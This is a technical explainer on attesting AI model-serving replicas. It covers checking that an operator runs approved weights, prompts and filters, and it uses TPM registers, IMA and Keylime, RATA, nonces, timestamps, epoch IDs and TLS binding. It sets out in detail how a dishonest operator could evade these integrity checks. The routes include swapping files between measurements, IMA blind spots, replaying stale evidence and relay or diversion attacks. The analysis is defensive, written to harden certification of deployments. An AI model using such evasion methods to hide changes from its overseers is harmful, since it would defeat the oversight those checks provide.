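If a machine measures itself repeatedly, an attacker has to undo any changes before each measurement. According to Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, the attacker has to know when a measurement is about to start, have somewhere unmeasured to hide while it runs, and be able to reinstall quickly afterwards. If any one of these is removed, the attack is still possible but no longer certain to succeed.

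An attacker on replica 5 currently needs none of the three conditions, since the loader runs on Monday and doesn't check the files again. If the loader hashed the policy files whenever a nonce arrived, an attacker would need the conditions, and an engineer with full control of the machine could meet all three. The engineer would know from the nonce's arrival that a measurement was about to happen. They could keep the altered prompt in the serving software's memory, put the approved file on the disk for the measurement, and swap the files back a second later. Swapping 140 GB of weights would be slower and would probably interrupt the service, unless the machine had memory for two copies.

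Kovah and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE built a system in which a Windows computer computes a checksum of its own code. The verifier times the answer, because forging the checksum takes longer than computing it. An outside group used several TOCTOU attacks when it tried to break the system, which persuaded the designers to take such attacks seriously.

They doubt that self-checking software can hide the start of a measurement from an attacker with equal privileges, who can always insert code just before the check begins. A monitor outside the attacked system can start the measurement at a time the attacker can't predict. Measuring all of memory would leave no unmeasured place for attack code, but a running system's working memory has no approved value to compare with. They therefore concentrate on reinstallation and close several routes through which attack code could regain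 control after the check, such as altered return addresses.

These measures make a change harder to hide but don't prevent it. A certifier can instead ask the operator to lock the system so that nothing can change, record every change permanently, or have the system respond to a change by withdrawing the key the replica needs to serve customers.

### Locking the running system

A locked replica provides no way to change its code, weights or policies after start-up. Its image must have no administrator login, a read-only system disk and a kernel that blocks new modules. The serving software reads the policy bundle once and has no function for loading an adapter or new weights while it runs. The certifier checks the image for all of these properties.

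Linux can also check individual files, using a part of the kernel called the *Integrity Measurement Architecture* (IMA). In its "enforce" setting, IMA can compare a file with a stored hash whenever a program reads it, and deny access if they differ. This wouldn't stop an engineer with write access from making the Wednesday edit because, according to the IMA documentation, the kernel updates the stored hash when a program finishes writing to the file. After the engineer saves the new prompt, the kernel stores its hash, and the serving software then reads a file that matches. The setting is more useful against someone who alters the disk while the system is off. To stop the engineer, the certifier would have to require a signature instead of a hash, made with a key that the operator doesn't hold.

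Locking means that every policy change requires a restart. If each replica needs ten minutes to start, as replica 5 did on Monday, the company needs 80 minutes to update all eight in turn, with seven serving at any moment. That is tolerable for a planned release, but much less attractive when users have just found a way around a filter and the company wants to tighten it immediately. Engineers also can't log in to investigate a faulty replica, and a company that serves different adapters to different customers must get every adapter approved before the replica starts.

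A lock blocks only the methods of change its designers know about, so an intruder who finds a flaw in the kernel can still alter a program in memory, as Bratus and colleagues did. But with the lock in place, an engineer has to break into the company's own machine to change the prompt on a running replica.

### Recording changes in a register that nobody can rewind

Where a change has to stay possible, the machine can record it. A TPM register doesn't accept a new value directly. Software can only *extend* it, which means that the TPM combines the old value $R$ with a new measurement $m$ and stores the hash of both:

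$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}},\ m).$$

The machine also keeps an ordinary log of all the measurements. The verifier recalculates the register's value from the log and compares it with the signed value. If somebody has deleted or altered a log entry, the values won't match. An intruder who takes over the machine on Wednesday can therefore prevent further entries, but can't remove Tuesday's entries without the verifier detecting it.

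SEV-SNP's launch digest cannot be updated after launch, so an AMD machine needs additional registers to record later changes. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes a virtual TPM, a software version of the TPM chip, that provides these registers. It runs inside the confidential virtual machine but out of reach of its operating system. AMD's signed report proves the virtual TPM's origin, as a manufacturer's certificate does for a physical TPM.

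In the example deployment, the measured software has to record a prompt change before it takes effect. It hashes the new prompt, extends the register with the hash, and only then uses the prompt. The entry stays even if the engineer restores the old file before the next check, so restoring it quickly no longer hides the change.

Restarting the machine clears the register, so an operator could serve customers under an altered prompt on Wednesday, restart overnight and present a log on Thursday that doesn't show the change. To catch this, the verifier has to collect the log while the machine is running and treat an unexplained restart as a gap in the history.

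### RATA: a record kept by hardware

On very small devices, hardware can record changes without help from the operating system. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020) present such a design, called RATA, in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*. It is for microcontrollers with about 64 KB of addressable memory and targets malware that is installed and removed between measurements. In their example, somebody reprograms a city's electricity sensors to report false readings, then restores the correct program just before the daily attestation. They calculate, using plausible figures, that measuring often enough to catch fast malware would leave a sensor less than 22% of its processor time for its real work.

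RATA adds a small circuit that watches the signals between the processor and its memory. Whenever anything writes to the region that holds the program, the circuit notes the current time in a reserved field. Writes by devices count too. Software can read this field but not change it, and an attempt to do so resets the device. The field lies inside the attested region, so the device's reply covers it:

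$$A = \text{HMAC}(k_c,\ M).$$

Here $M$ is the contents of the attested region, including the time of the last write, and $k_c$ is a key that the device derives from its secret and the verifier's challenge $c$. HMAC is a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without that key. The verifier accepts the reply if $A$ is correct for the approved program and the last write came before a time $t_0$ that the verifier chooses, such as the time of the last authorised update. Malware has to write to program memory to erase itself, and that write updates the recorded time.

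This version needs a reliable clock, which cheap microcontrollers often lack. The clockless version stores a challenge in the field instead of a time. After a write to program memory, the next genuine request from the verifier puts its own challenge in the field, and later requests leave it there unless memory has been written again. If the field contains Monday's challenge and nothing changes, Tuesday's reply still contains Monday's challenge. If malware arrives on Tuesday night and erases itself before Wednesday's request, Wednesday's reply contains Wednesday's challenge, even though the program is correct again. This shows that program memory was written between the two attestations, but not at what hour.

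This works only if the device authenticates each request. Otherwise the malware could resubmit Monday's challenge and restore the old value.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues verified the circuit's logic with a model checker, a program that examines every state the circuit can reach. For the version with a clock, the checker confirmed that software can't write to the field without causing a reset, and that the circuit records a new time if and only if program memory changes. A separate mathematical proof shows that a device with these properties can't hide a change made after $t_0$, provided that the underlying attestation scheme is secure. Neither result covers an attacker who tampers with the hardware. The guarantee also applies only to program memory, so the field doesn't record an attack that alters the program's data.

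### Why a GPU server can't simply copy it

The design relies on its devices being simple. A microcontroller of this kind runs its program directly from one fixed region of memory, can't execute anything stored elsewhere, and has no page tables. A server, however, copies programs from disk into whatever memory is free. Its page tables can also redirect the processor to different code without any write to the measured code, as Bratus and colleagues showed. A circuit that detects only writes to that code would miss this redirection.

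The restriction to program memory is an even bigger problem here. A server treats weights, adapters, thresholds and prompts as data, so even a perfect copy of RATA that protected the serving software's code would not show which model it served. The weights are also in the GPU's memory, alongside working data that changes with every token the model generates, so a monitor would have to distinguish the parts that should not change.

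RATA's basic idea does suit model weights, though. Weights shouldn't change between loading and shutdown, so a GPU could in principle record the last write to the memory that holds them. RATA can usually skip re-reading memory if its record shows no new write, and a GPU that did the same could attest to 140 GB of weights without hashing them again. But only the manufacturer could build this, and the NVIDIA evidence that Hess and colleagues describe doesn't cover writes to the GPU's memory.

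### IMA and Keylime on ordinary servers

Servers have to rely on software to record changes. On Linux this is usually the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which can log files as well as refuse them. When a program opens or runs a file, the kernel hashes it, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register. The administrator sets a policy that determines which files are measured.

Keylime, an open-source project, collects these logs from many machines. Each machine runs a program called the agent. A verifier running elsewhere sends the agent a nonce and a list of registers. The agent returns the signed registers with the logs, and the verifier compares each log entry with a list of permitted hashes. With the virtual TPM described above, Keylime works almost unchanged in a confidential virtual machine. According to the project's *Attestation Security*, Keylime can attest the boot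 process, the files in IMA's log and the TPM registers themselves. None of these shows what happens to a program or a set of weights in memory after the file is read.

Ruffin and colleagues tested this combination in a 2025 case study. They found five weaknesses that let an attacker evade IMA-based detection, and unexpected operating system updates caused attestation failures on machines that nobody had attacked, according to *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026). *PRA-TLS* adds that automatically generated policies mitigate these problems, but that the verifier still has to monitor the machines continuously.

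The false alarms are easier to avoid on an AI replica than on an office server. If the certifier builds the image and none of its software updates itself, the same build can produce the list of permitted hashes. The missed changes are harder to deal with. In a February 2025 message to the Linux kernel's integrity mailing list, University of Illinois researcher Nicholas Wang described several, based on his group's experiments with Keylime.

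One gap arises because IMA measures an unchanged file only once. Administrators often configure Keylime to ignore folders whose contents change constantly. An attacker can run a program from an ignored folder, so that IMA logs it and Keylime ignores the entry, and then move the program elsewhere on the same disk partition. IMA treats it as the same file, so until the machine restarts, IMA adds no new entry and Keylime does not check the program in its new location.

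The same behavior hides a return to an old version. If a machine runs a faulty program, then a corrected one, then the faulty one again, the log contains no third entry. This is a serious limitation for a policy bundle. Suppose the certifier withdraws version 1 of a filter because it lets dangerous replies through, and approves version 2. The log shows that the replica has used both versions since it started, but if the operator goes back to version 1, the log doesn't record the change.

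The other difficulty Wang raises is that IMA can miss scripts. IMA measures a script that a user runs directly, but if the user starts an interpreter such as Python and passes it the script, IMA measures only the interpreter. Model-serving software is largely written in Python, so under a careless policy the log could prove that a genuine Python interpreter was present but omit most of the code that runs the model. Linux has since added a way for interpreters to have the kernel check a script before they run it, which lets IMA measure the script, but each interpreter has to be adapted to use it.

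A certifier can avoid most of this by having IMA measure every file that the serving software reads, whatever its type. Wang suspects that such a policy would be unmanageable on a general-purpose machine. It should be easier to manage on a replica that reads a few hundred known files and then answers requests for days, but the certifier would still need to check the policy's exceptions. The sample policy in Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* excludes temporary file systems, which Linux keeps in memory. A loader that copies weights into protected memory before use might well put them in one of these file systems.

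All of this depends on the kernel, which keeps the log. *PDRIMA* (2025), a run-time measurement design for ARM processors, criticizes a series of IMA extensions on these grounds, since an attacker who controls the kernel can undermine every one of them. PRA-TLS, designed by Sasaki and colleagues, also depends on the kernel. It targets Intel's SGX, which protects a small part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, and it measures the unprotected application each time that application calls the protected part. A trusted background program takes the measurement, and IMA provides evidence of that program's integrity.

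Sasaki and colleagues used an automated tool to prove that an attacker can't replay or forge the evidence. But they assume that nobody alters the kernel or the background program after start-up, an assumption that Bratus and colleagues' attacker had broken. With the extra checks, opening a connection also took a median of 1.3 seconds, compared with less than 3 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted connection.

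### Taking away the key

A record doesn't protect customers who use the service before somebody reads the record. Alternatively, the replica can lose the use of its key automatically. A TPM can tie a key to a particular register value and refuse to use the key once the value changes. Bratus and colleagues mention a certificate authority that guards its signing key this way, but they also point out that the key stays usable after a change in memory that never reaches the register.

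When a machine fails a Keylime check, the verifier tells the other machines to stop accepting its key, so the compromised machine doesn't have to cooperate. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a test on physical servers in which someone ran a script that was not on the permitted list. Keylime detected it in under a second, and the whole process of cutting the server off from the others took about three seconds. SUSE, which ships Keylime's agent with one of its Linux systems, also documents custom scripts that run when a machine fails a check.

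Three seconds is a good result for servers that belong to one organisation and all receive notices from the same verifier. The clients of a public AI service don't receive Keylime's notices, so in the example deployment the gateway would have to receive them and stop sending requests to replica 5. If clients connect to the replica directly, withdrawing its key prevents new connections but not the use of existing ones, because an encrypted connection uses its own temporary keys once it is open. The replica would have to close those connections, or a client could keep receiving answers for up to 30 minutes.

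Automatic withdrawal also makes every false alarm disruptive. An update that changes one unlisted file would fail on all eight replicas at about the same time, and the service would go down. A cautious operator will be tempted to replace withdrawal with a warning, so the certifier should find out which is in force.

### Four changes to replica 5

Suppose an engineer tries four things on Wednesday. The table shows what happens on a locked image and on an unlocked image that uses IMA and a virtual TPM. On the unlocked image (last column), withdrawing the key works only for changes that the machine logs.

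| Attempted change | Locked image | Unlocked image with IMA and a virtual TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Load a different adapter | Blocked | Logged if the adapter comes from a file that the policy covers; missed if it arrives over the network |
| Change a filter threshold | Blocked | Logged if the software rereads a settings file; missed if a command changes the value in memory |
| Edit the system prompt on disk | Blocked | Logged when the software rereads the file; missed if the engineer restores a version used since start-up |
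| Alter weights in GPU memory | Ordinary routes blocked; missed if an intruder exploits a flaw | Missed |

The threshold is the easiest setting to overlook. Many services let staff change such settings with an administrative command instead of editing a file, and IMA measures only files. The serving software therefore has to extend the register itself before it applies the new value, and the certifier has to check in the source code that every such command does this.

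The company can use different defences for different components. It can lock the code and weights, since a new model needs a new certificate anyway and a restart adds little to that delay. It could allow policy updates only through the loader, which keeps running and accepts a new bundle only if the certifier has signed it. The loader then extends the register with the bundle's hash and a number that goes up by one at every update, and passes the bundle to the serving software. Because of the number, going back to an earlier version also creates a new entry. The company can tighten a filter within minutes of getting the signature, and the verifier can tell which version is in force. However, a certifier has to be available at short notice to sign updates.

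The engineer could still try to change the weights in the GPU's memory. Some serving software includes functions for replacing the weights of a running model, which developers use during training, and the certifier should make sure that the approved image doesn't contain them. Without those functions or a login, the engineer would need to exploit a flaw in the serving software or the kernel. Neither the log nor NVIDIA's evidence would show a change made that way, and the only way to find it would be to examine the model again while it runs.

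## Proving that evidence is recent with nonces, timestamps and epoch IDs

A register that records every change doesn't help if the verifier sees an old copy. Suppose replica 5 signs a clean report on Tuesday, and an engineer edits the system prompt on Wednesday. If the company can present Tuesday's report again on Thursday, the verifier won't see the new register entry. The verifier has to reject evidence that is too old.

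The client has to treat attestation results the same way, because either the machine or the certifier's requirements may have changed. If AMD announced a firmware flaw this morning and the certifier raised the minimum patch level, a result from yesterday still reflects the old minimum.

Birkholz and colleagues' architecture document describes three ways to establish age: timestamps, nonces and epoch IDs (identifiers that a separate service broadcasts to all parties at intervals). With any of them, the verifier or the client compares an estimated age with a limit it chooses.

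### Timestamps

Replica 5 adds the current time to its evidence before signing it, and the verifier compares that time with its own clock. The verifier's result includes its issue and expiry times, which the client compares with its own clock. This method requires no extra messages and no records kept between checks. But all three parties need roughly synchronized clocks that the others have reason to trust.

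Birkholz and colleagues write the checks as inequalities. The capital letters in the table stand for the events in Thursday's timeline: value generated (VG), evidence generated (EG), result generated (RG), result appraised (RA), operation performed (OP) and result expired (RX). The lowercase letter shows whether the time came from the clock of the attester (a), the verifier (v) or the relying party (r), which here is the client. The limit $\theta$ can differ from row to row.

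| Question | Check | Replica 5 on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Did the replica sign the evidence recently? | $RG_v - EG_a < \theta$ | A few seconds |
| Did it measure the weights recently? | $RG_v - VG_a < \theta$ | 76 hours 50 minutes |
| Was the result recent when the client accepted it? | $RA_r - RG_v < \theta$ | 40 minutes |
| Was it still recent when the client sent its request? | $OP_r - RG_v < \theta$ | 55 minutes |
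| Was the result still valid at that moment? | $OP_r < RX_v$ | Yes, 14:55 is before 15:00 |

The check on the weights works only if the evidence gives a separate time for that measurement and the verifier believes it.

The limits also have to allow for differences between clocks. If replica 5's clock runs ten seconds ahead, its evidence is ten seconds older than it looks, and a 60-second limit lets through evidence that is 70 seconds old.

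A clock that the operator can set is much worse. On Monday, the company could set replica 5's clock forward to Thursday afternoon, have the replica sign a report, and set the clock back. On Thursday afternoon, the stored report would look a few seconds old.

Birkholz and colleagues noted in 2023 that many TEEs had no internal clock and couldn't trust an external one. AMD's processors now have Secure TSC, a counter that measures elapsed time and that the hypervisor can't influence. According to the October 2026 version of Meta's white paper, WhatsApp's virtual machines get an authenticated time over the network when they start, then count forward from it with Secure TSC. A certifier would still have to check the software that does this, since an operator who writes the image could make it report false times.

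### Nonces

If the replica has no trustworthy clock, the verifier can do the timing. It sends a nonce and notes when it did so (NS, for nonce sent). Because the signature can't be older than the nonce it contains, the verifier only has to check that

$$RG_v - NS_v < \theta.$$

Both times come from the verifier's clock, but each attestation takes an extra round trip, and the verifier has to store each nonce until the reply arrives or the time limit passes.

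The client has a similar problem, because the replica could show it an old result. If the client and the verifier have no common clock, the client sends a nonce of its own. The replica returns that nonce with the stored result and reports how long ago it signed the original evidence. This interval runs from EG to the moment when the replica passes on the result (RR), both on the replica's clock. The client checks that

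$$(OP_r - NS_r) + (RR_a - EG_a) < \theta.$$

The verifier signed the result before the client's nonce existed, so the result cannot contain the nonce or the interval. The replica can sign both with a key that the verifier vouched for in the result.

The verifier can also give its result a lifetime, expressed as a duration instead of a clock time. The client then checks that the time since it sent its nonce is shorter than this lifetime ($OP_r - NS_r < RX_v - RG_v$). This check is weak on its own because a three-hour-old result with a one-hour lifetime would pass if the client had just sent its nonce. The client therefore also needs the longer check, which includes the time since the replica signed the evidence.

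In the background-check arrangement, the client passes the verifier's nonce to the replica (NR, for nonce relayed) and later forwards the evidence to the verifier (ER, for evidence relayed). The two checks are $OP_r - NR_r < \theta$ and $OP_r - ER_r < RX_v - RG_v$. Because the verifier issues the result only after the client forwards the evidence, counting the result's age from ER starts slightly early, so an old result can't pass as a new one.

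### A fresh nonce and a nine-day-old digest

Suppose replica 5 keeps running until Wednesday of the following week. The verifier sends a nonce at 09:10 that day and finishes judging the evidence two seconds later, well within a one-minute limit. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The digest of the weights is nine days old, because the loader computed it at 09:10 on the first Monday.

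To cover the measurement, the verifier has to add the claim age:

$$(RG_v - NS_v) + (EG_a - VG_a) < \theta.$$

For replica 5, the left-hand side is two seconds plus nine days. The sum never understates the digest's age, but it slightly overstates it because it double-counts the time between sending the nonce and signing the evidence.

A nine-day-old claim may be acceptable for weights on a locked image, but not for a policy file that an engineer can edit. A certifier should therefore set a separate age limit for each kind of claim, so the replica has to report a separate age for each.

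The verifier measures the first interval itself but relies on the replica to report the second. Birkholz and colleagues allow the verifier to add the two only if it trusts the attester to report the second interval correctly. In the example deployment, the loader would record when it finished hashing and later write the elapsed time into the document that the report covers. The security processor signs a hash of that document without checking the elapsed time.

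The certifier can read the loader's code and identify it by the launch digest. The remaining threats are an intruder who takes over the virtual machine after launch and a host that slows the clock the loader reads, so that nine days look like nine minutes. Secure TSC would stop the host from slowing the clock. This would work even on a machine without access to the time of day, because calculating a claim's age requires only the elapsed time.

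### Replay in WhatsApp's Private Processing

When Hess and colleagues reviewed WhatsApp's system, its attestation had no protection against replay (finding 7, high severity). The server sent each connecting phone a certificate containing an attestation report. The report included a hash of the certificate's public key, which linked the key to a confidential virtual machine running approved software. But the report contained no timestamp and no nonce from the phone, so the server could reuse the same certificate and report for any number of connections.

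An attacker who extracted the private key from one virtual machine could therefore impersonate the service from then on, using ordinary hardware. Hess and colleagues describe a scenario in which the attackers are Meta engineers who can change network settings but have no access to the protected servers. They buy an AMD processor, boot the genuine WhatsApp image on it, and use a malicious memory device to extract the key. The phones didn't check whose processor had signed the report, so a report from the engineers' own machine would pass. The engineers then install a server inside Meta's network, in front of the real virtual machines. It presents the stolen certificate to phones, forwards their requests to the genuine system, and records requests and replies in readable form.

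Hess and colleagues also rated the attack as highly difficult, since somebody still has to break into a virtual machine. But the missing nonce made that break-in much more practical, because the attacker had to succeed only once. Tampering with memory requires physical access and is often unreliable or conspicuous, and some attacks that infer a key indirectly, for instance from timing, need millions of signatures. These obstacles matter less when the attacker can work in a private laboratory and try as often as necessary. Trail of Bits later made the same point, writing that without freshness, a break-in that should have exposed one session becomes a permanent backdoor.

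Meta's fix uses a nonce, a random number that phones already send in the first message of an encrypted connection. The server now includes this nonce in the attestation report, and the phone rejects any report whose nonce doesn't match. This adds no round trip. Hess and colleagues list the finding as resolved.

Meta's white paper now describes the complete procedure. For each request, software inside the virtual machine creates a new key pair and a new certificate. It bundles the phone's nonce with the processor's certificates and proofs for the other measured files. The signed report covers both the new public key and a hash of the bundle. Meta lists theft of a certificate's private key as a threat and the nonce as the defence against it.

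Meta instead uses timestamps to check whether the approval of a piece of software has expired. The phone sends its own time with each request. When one virtual machine checks another, it uses the later of the phone's time and its own, so a host that holds back the machine's clock can't easily make an expired approval look valid.

The white paper also claims that renewing the evidence in every session lets clients trust the virtual machines "at all times". That goes too far, because an intruder who took over a machine after launch could obtain equally fresh reports while they had access. The nonce does stop the intruder from impersonating the service after losing that access.

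### Epoch IDs

If the eight replicas in the example deployment attest once an hour, the verifier handles 192 nonces a day, which is easy. Managing nonces is harder for a verifier that serves tens of thousands of machines from a pool of servers, because the server that receives a reply may not be the one that sent the nonce.

With epoch IDs, a distributor sends everyone the same new identifier every few minutes. The replica includes the latest ID in its evidence, and the verifier checks whether that ID is current. Only the distributor needs a clock. The verifier stores only a few recent IDs, however many machines it serves. An ID doesn't have to be a time or even a number, and any number of machines can reuse the same one.

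Suppose the distributor sends ID A at 14:00, B at 14:05 and C at 14:10, and the verifier accepts the current ID and the previous one. Replica 5 signs evidence containing A one second after 14:00. The verifier accepts A until C arrives, so at 14:09:59 this evidence still passes, although it is almost ten minutes old. If C takes 20 seconds to reach the verifier, the evidence passes for another 20 seconds. With epochs of length $E$, a window of $w$ IDs and a delivery delay of $d$, the greatest possible age is

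$$wE + d.$$

The claim age comes on top, as it does with a nonce.

The operator can also exploit the long window. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for such identifiers, warns that a machine can sign evidence while it is in a good state and release it later in the same window. Replica 5 could sign at 14:00 with a clean register, load an unapproved filter at 14:01, and hand over the 14:00 evidence at 14:09. With a nonce, it couldn't sign until the verifier's challenge arrived, and a response limit of a few seconds would leave little time to load the filter between signing and handing over the evidence.

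The verifier can accidentally lengthen the gap. Suppose it accepts the evidence just before 14:10 and labels the result with the current ID, B. A client with the same two-ID window would accept that result until 14:15, 15 minutes after replica 5 signed. The draft prevents this by requiring the result to stay linked to the ID in the original evidence.

### What happens when the epoch changes

An epoch ID doesn't reach every machine at once. If B reaches replica 5 at 14:05:00 and the verifier at 14:05:02, the replica can send evidence in between with an ID that the verifier hasn't received yet. If B reaches the verifier first, the replica can send evidence with an ID that the verifier has already replaced. A verifier that accepts only its current ID would reject the evidence in both cases, even though the replica has only just signed it.

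Keeping the previous ID in the window lets the verifier accept evidence from the slow replica. If a replica uses an ID that the verifier hasn't received yet, Birkholz and colleagues suggest in the architecture document that the verifier could hold the message until the ID arrives, or tell the replica to try again. They also suggest that the replica could send both its current and previous IDs, or that the distributor could use a signed counter, so that a verifier whose latest number is 41 recognises 42 as newer.

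The number of IDs the verifier has to keep depends on the longest delay between the first and last machines to receive an ID, relative to the length of an epoch. If some machines receive each ID 30 seconds after others, ten-second epochs require a window of four IDs and one-second epochs require a window of 31. Shortening the epochs further gains little, because the verifier still has to accept a 30-second-old ID in new evidence from the last machines to receive it, and a machine that received the same ID earlier could have signed its evidence 30 seconds ago.

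A narrower window would reject healthy machines, while a wider one gives a dishonest operator more time to use old evidence. Eight replicas in one data centre receive the IDs almost simultaneously, so the company could use short epochs and a window of two. Replicas on several continents would need longer epochs or a wider window.

### Attacks on the broadcast

An attacker on the network who can alter epoch IDs could keep sending A to everybody, so that evidence containing A is never treated as stale. If the distributor signs each ID and the recipients check the signature, the attacker can't invent or change one.

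Signatures don't stop an attacker from dropping messages. If replica 5 receives no new IDs, its evidence becomes permanently stale and clients stop using it. If the verifier receives no new IDs, it stays in an old epoch and rejects everyone's new evidence. Birkholz and colleagues expect most such cases to cause an outage, which at least attracts attention.

Reordering messages is more dangerous than dropping them because it can return the verifier to an earlier epoch. Sequence numbers make both detectable, because a dropped message leaves a gap and a reordered one arrives with a lower number than the message before it.

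Signatures and sequence numbers don't expose delay. If a compromised router delays every epoch ID by an hour but forwards them in order, each signature is valid and no number is missing, so at 14:00 the verifier takes the 13:00 ID as current. If an intruder took over replica 5 at 13:30, evidence that the replica signed at 13:00 would still pass. If the replicas also receive their IDs through that router, evidence from uncompromised machines matches too, and nothing appears to be wrong.

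A simple timer would help only a little. A verifier that expects an ID every five minutes would notice an hour of silence, but an attacker could lengthen each interval by ten seconds and build up an hour's delay in 31 hours. It would be better for the verifier to include its own nonce when it requests the current ID from the distributor, because a signed reply that contains the nonce can't be older than the request. This takes one nonce per epoch, however many machines the verifier serves. In the example deployment, the certifier should also run the distributor, since the operator controls the replicas' network.

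### The Epoch Markers draft

The architecture document explains epoch IDs but defines no message format for them, and the *Epoch Markers* draft supplies several. The distributor, which the draft calls the Epoch Bell, signs a marker that can contain a timestamp, an arbitrary value, a list of such values or a counter that only goes up. Anyone who steals the Bell's key can produce markers that look fresh, so Birkholz and colleagues advise protecting that key and accepting markers only from the expected issuer. Where each session needs its own proof, they suggest putting the verifier's nonce next to the marker in the evidence, so that others can still reuse the marker.

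Another format, the *epoclet*, is for verifiers that run on a pool of servers. A server sends the replica the current time and an HMAC of it, made with a key that all the servers share. Any server in the pool can later check when the challenge was issued by recomputing the HMAC, without a stored record of it. An epoclet is 44 to 64 bytes long, so it fits into the 64 bytes free in an AMD report. The servers need synchronised clocks. An epoclet also doesn't have to be unique, so it limits the age of evidence but doesn't by itself tie it to one session.

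The list of values would be a poor choice for a certifier. The draft proposes it for devices with very slow connections, which receive a list in advance and use the next value each time they attest. That works if the device doesn't use any values early. But an operator who received a week's values on Monday could have an approved replica sign evidence for all of them that day, change the model, and then submit the stored evidence one piece at a time. The draft recommends that each deployment fix which marker types it accepts, and a certifier who distrusts the operator should exclude lists.

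*Epoch Markers* is not yet a standard. The IETF's status page, *draft-ietf-rats-epoch-markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), lists February 2026 as the target for the working group's last call for comments. In early March it showed follow-up work by the draft's shepherd, who guides it towards publication. The May version was intended for the standards track, but several of its code numbers were only proposed. The July version, *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, 2026), is also a draft and expires on 4 January 2027. A certifier can try out the formats but shouldn't yet make a certificate depend on their details.

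### Choosing a method

The example deployment has few replicas and many clients, so it can combine nonces with timestamps. The verifier sends each replica a nonce, and the clients use their ordinary clocks to check the timestamps in the verifier's results. If every client sent its own nonce, the security processor would have to sign a report for each new connection. WhatsApp accepts this extra work because a stolen key would expose private messages.

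A verifier can also combine nonces and timestamps when replicas have tamper-proof clocks that don't agree with its own. Birkholz and colleagues suggest measuring the difference with one nonce exchange, after which timestamps are enough.

| Replicas | Clients | Trusted clocks | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | The certifier only | The certifier's | A nonce for each attestation |
| Few | Many | The verifier's and the clients' | Nonces for the replicas, timestamped results for the clients |
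| Enough to sign a report per connection | Many, with secrets to protect | Each client's own timer | The client's nonce in every new connection |
| Many | Many | Everyone's, synchronised | Timestamps throughout |
| Many | Many | Everyone's, but the replicas' are not synchronised | One nonce exchange per replica to measure the difference, then timestamps |
| Many | Many | The verifier pool's and the clients' | Epoclets for the replicas, timestamped results for the clients |
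| Many | Many | The distributor's only | Epoch IDs, which the verifier and the clients request with a nonce |

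## Tying fresh evidence to the server that answers the request

A nonce can show that some machine signed a report a few seconds ago, but not that the client's connection ends at that machine. In the example deployment, a client might fetch evidence over one connection and send its request over another. If the load balancer picks among the eight replicas at random, the second connection reaches the replica that produced the evidence only one time in eight. In the other cases, the client has checked the wrong server, even without an attack.

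To prevent this, the client needs a *binding*, a cryptographic link between evidence and the connection or key it vouches for.

### Diversion and relay

Attackers can exploit a missing or weak binding in two ways. In *diversion*, which Sakurai (2026) describes in *TEE Anchor*, two machines run identical software in TEEs, and an attacker silently steers the client to the one the client didn't intend to use. In a *relay*, as Sasaki and colleagues define it, the attacker forwards the client's challenge to a genuine, approved machine and presents that machine's evidence as its own. The client then sends its request to the attacker's machine, which may have no TEE.

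Diversion does less damage to a certificate about weights, because the machine that answers did load the approved weights and its evidence is true. But that machine may belong to another company or stand in a building where somebody can tap its memory, or an intruder may have broken into it after launch.

If the evidence is relayed from another machine, the certificate no longer supports any claim about which model answered the request. Replica 5 could supply valid evidence for the approved 70-billion-parameter model while an ordinary server generates the replies with a smaller model.

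### How a secure connection starts

Most internet services encrypt their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), whose current version is TLS 1.3. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the opening exchange, or *handshake*. The client picks a secret number $x$ and sends a *key share* $X = g^x$. The server picks its own secret $y$ and replies with $Y = g^y$. Each side combines its secret with the other's share and gets the same value, $g^{xy}$, which an eavesdropper who sees only $X$ and $Y$ can't compute. Both derive their encryption keys from this value and the handshake messages.

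The server also sends a certificate that contains its name and a public key, and signs the messages so far with the matching private key. Finally, each side sends a check value to confirm that both have the same keys.

The server therefore holds two kinds of secret. Its signing key proves who it is and often stays the same for months. The number $y$, which is new for each connection, determines who can read the traffic. A thief with the signing key can impersonate the server on new connections, but can't decrypt traffic from a connection the real server made.

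### Attestation before, during or after the handshake

*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) sorts the designs by when the machine signs its evidence, rather than when the client receives it. Intel's RA-TLS, for example, delivers evidence during the handshake, inside the server's TLS certificate, but the machine may have signed the evidence long before.

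| When the machine signs | What it signs besides its measurements | Link to the session | Attacks found | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | A TLS public key | The server uses the matching private key in the handshake | Replay and diversion | The certificate authority's procedures and the application |
| During the handshake | A nonce from the client, the server's public key, or both | The nonce, the private key, or both | Diversion and relay | The TLS protocol and the application |
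| After the handshake | A value derived from the finished session | The session's own keys | None known | The application |

Evidence signed before the handshake can't be fresh for each session, as Sardar (2025) notes. Signing it afterwards adds an exchange of messages, and the client must wait until that exchange is complete to send its request.

The "none known" entry dates from March 2026 and comes from researchers who recommend that design, so it is weaker evidence than a proof of security. But they didn't favour the design until their own analyses changed their view. In a 2024 talk proposal, Sardar said attestation during the handshake offered high security and low latency, and criticised the later exchange as slow.

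### The first study: any server with the same software

Both of the group's main studies use ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. *Misbinding Raw Public Keys to Identities in TLS* (2024) explains that the modelled attacker controls the network and can read, change and insert messages, while encryption and signatures work perfectly. Any attack ProVerif finds therefore exploits a flaw in the protocol's logic.

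*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines RA-TLS and a proposed IETF protocol that adds a nonce to it. Both replace the ordinary certificate with evidence, and the server signs the handshake with a temporary key that the evidence covers. The client can check that approved software is running in a TEE, but no longer checks whose server it is. According to slides from a 2026 talk at the developers' conference FOSDEM, this is because no certificate authority vouches for the server and the measurements don't include its hostname.

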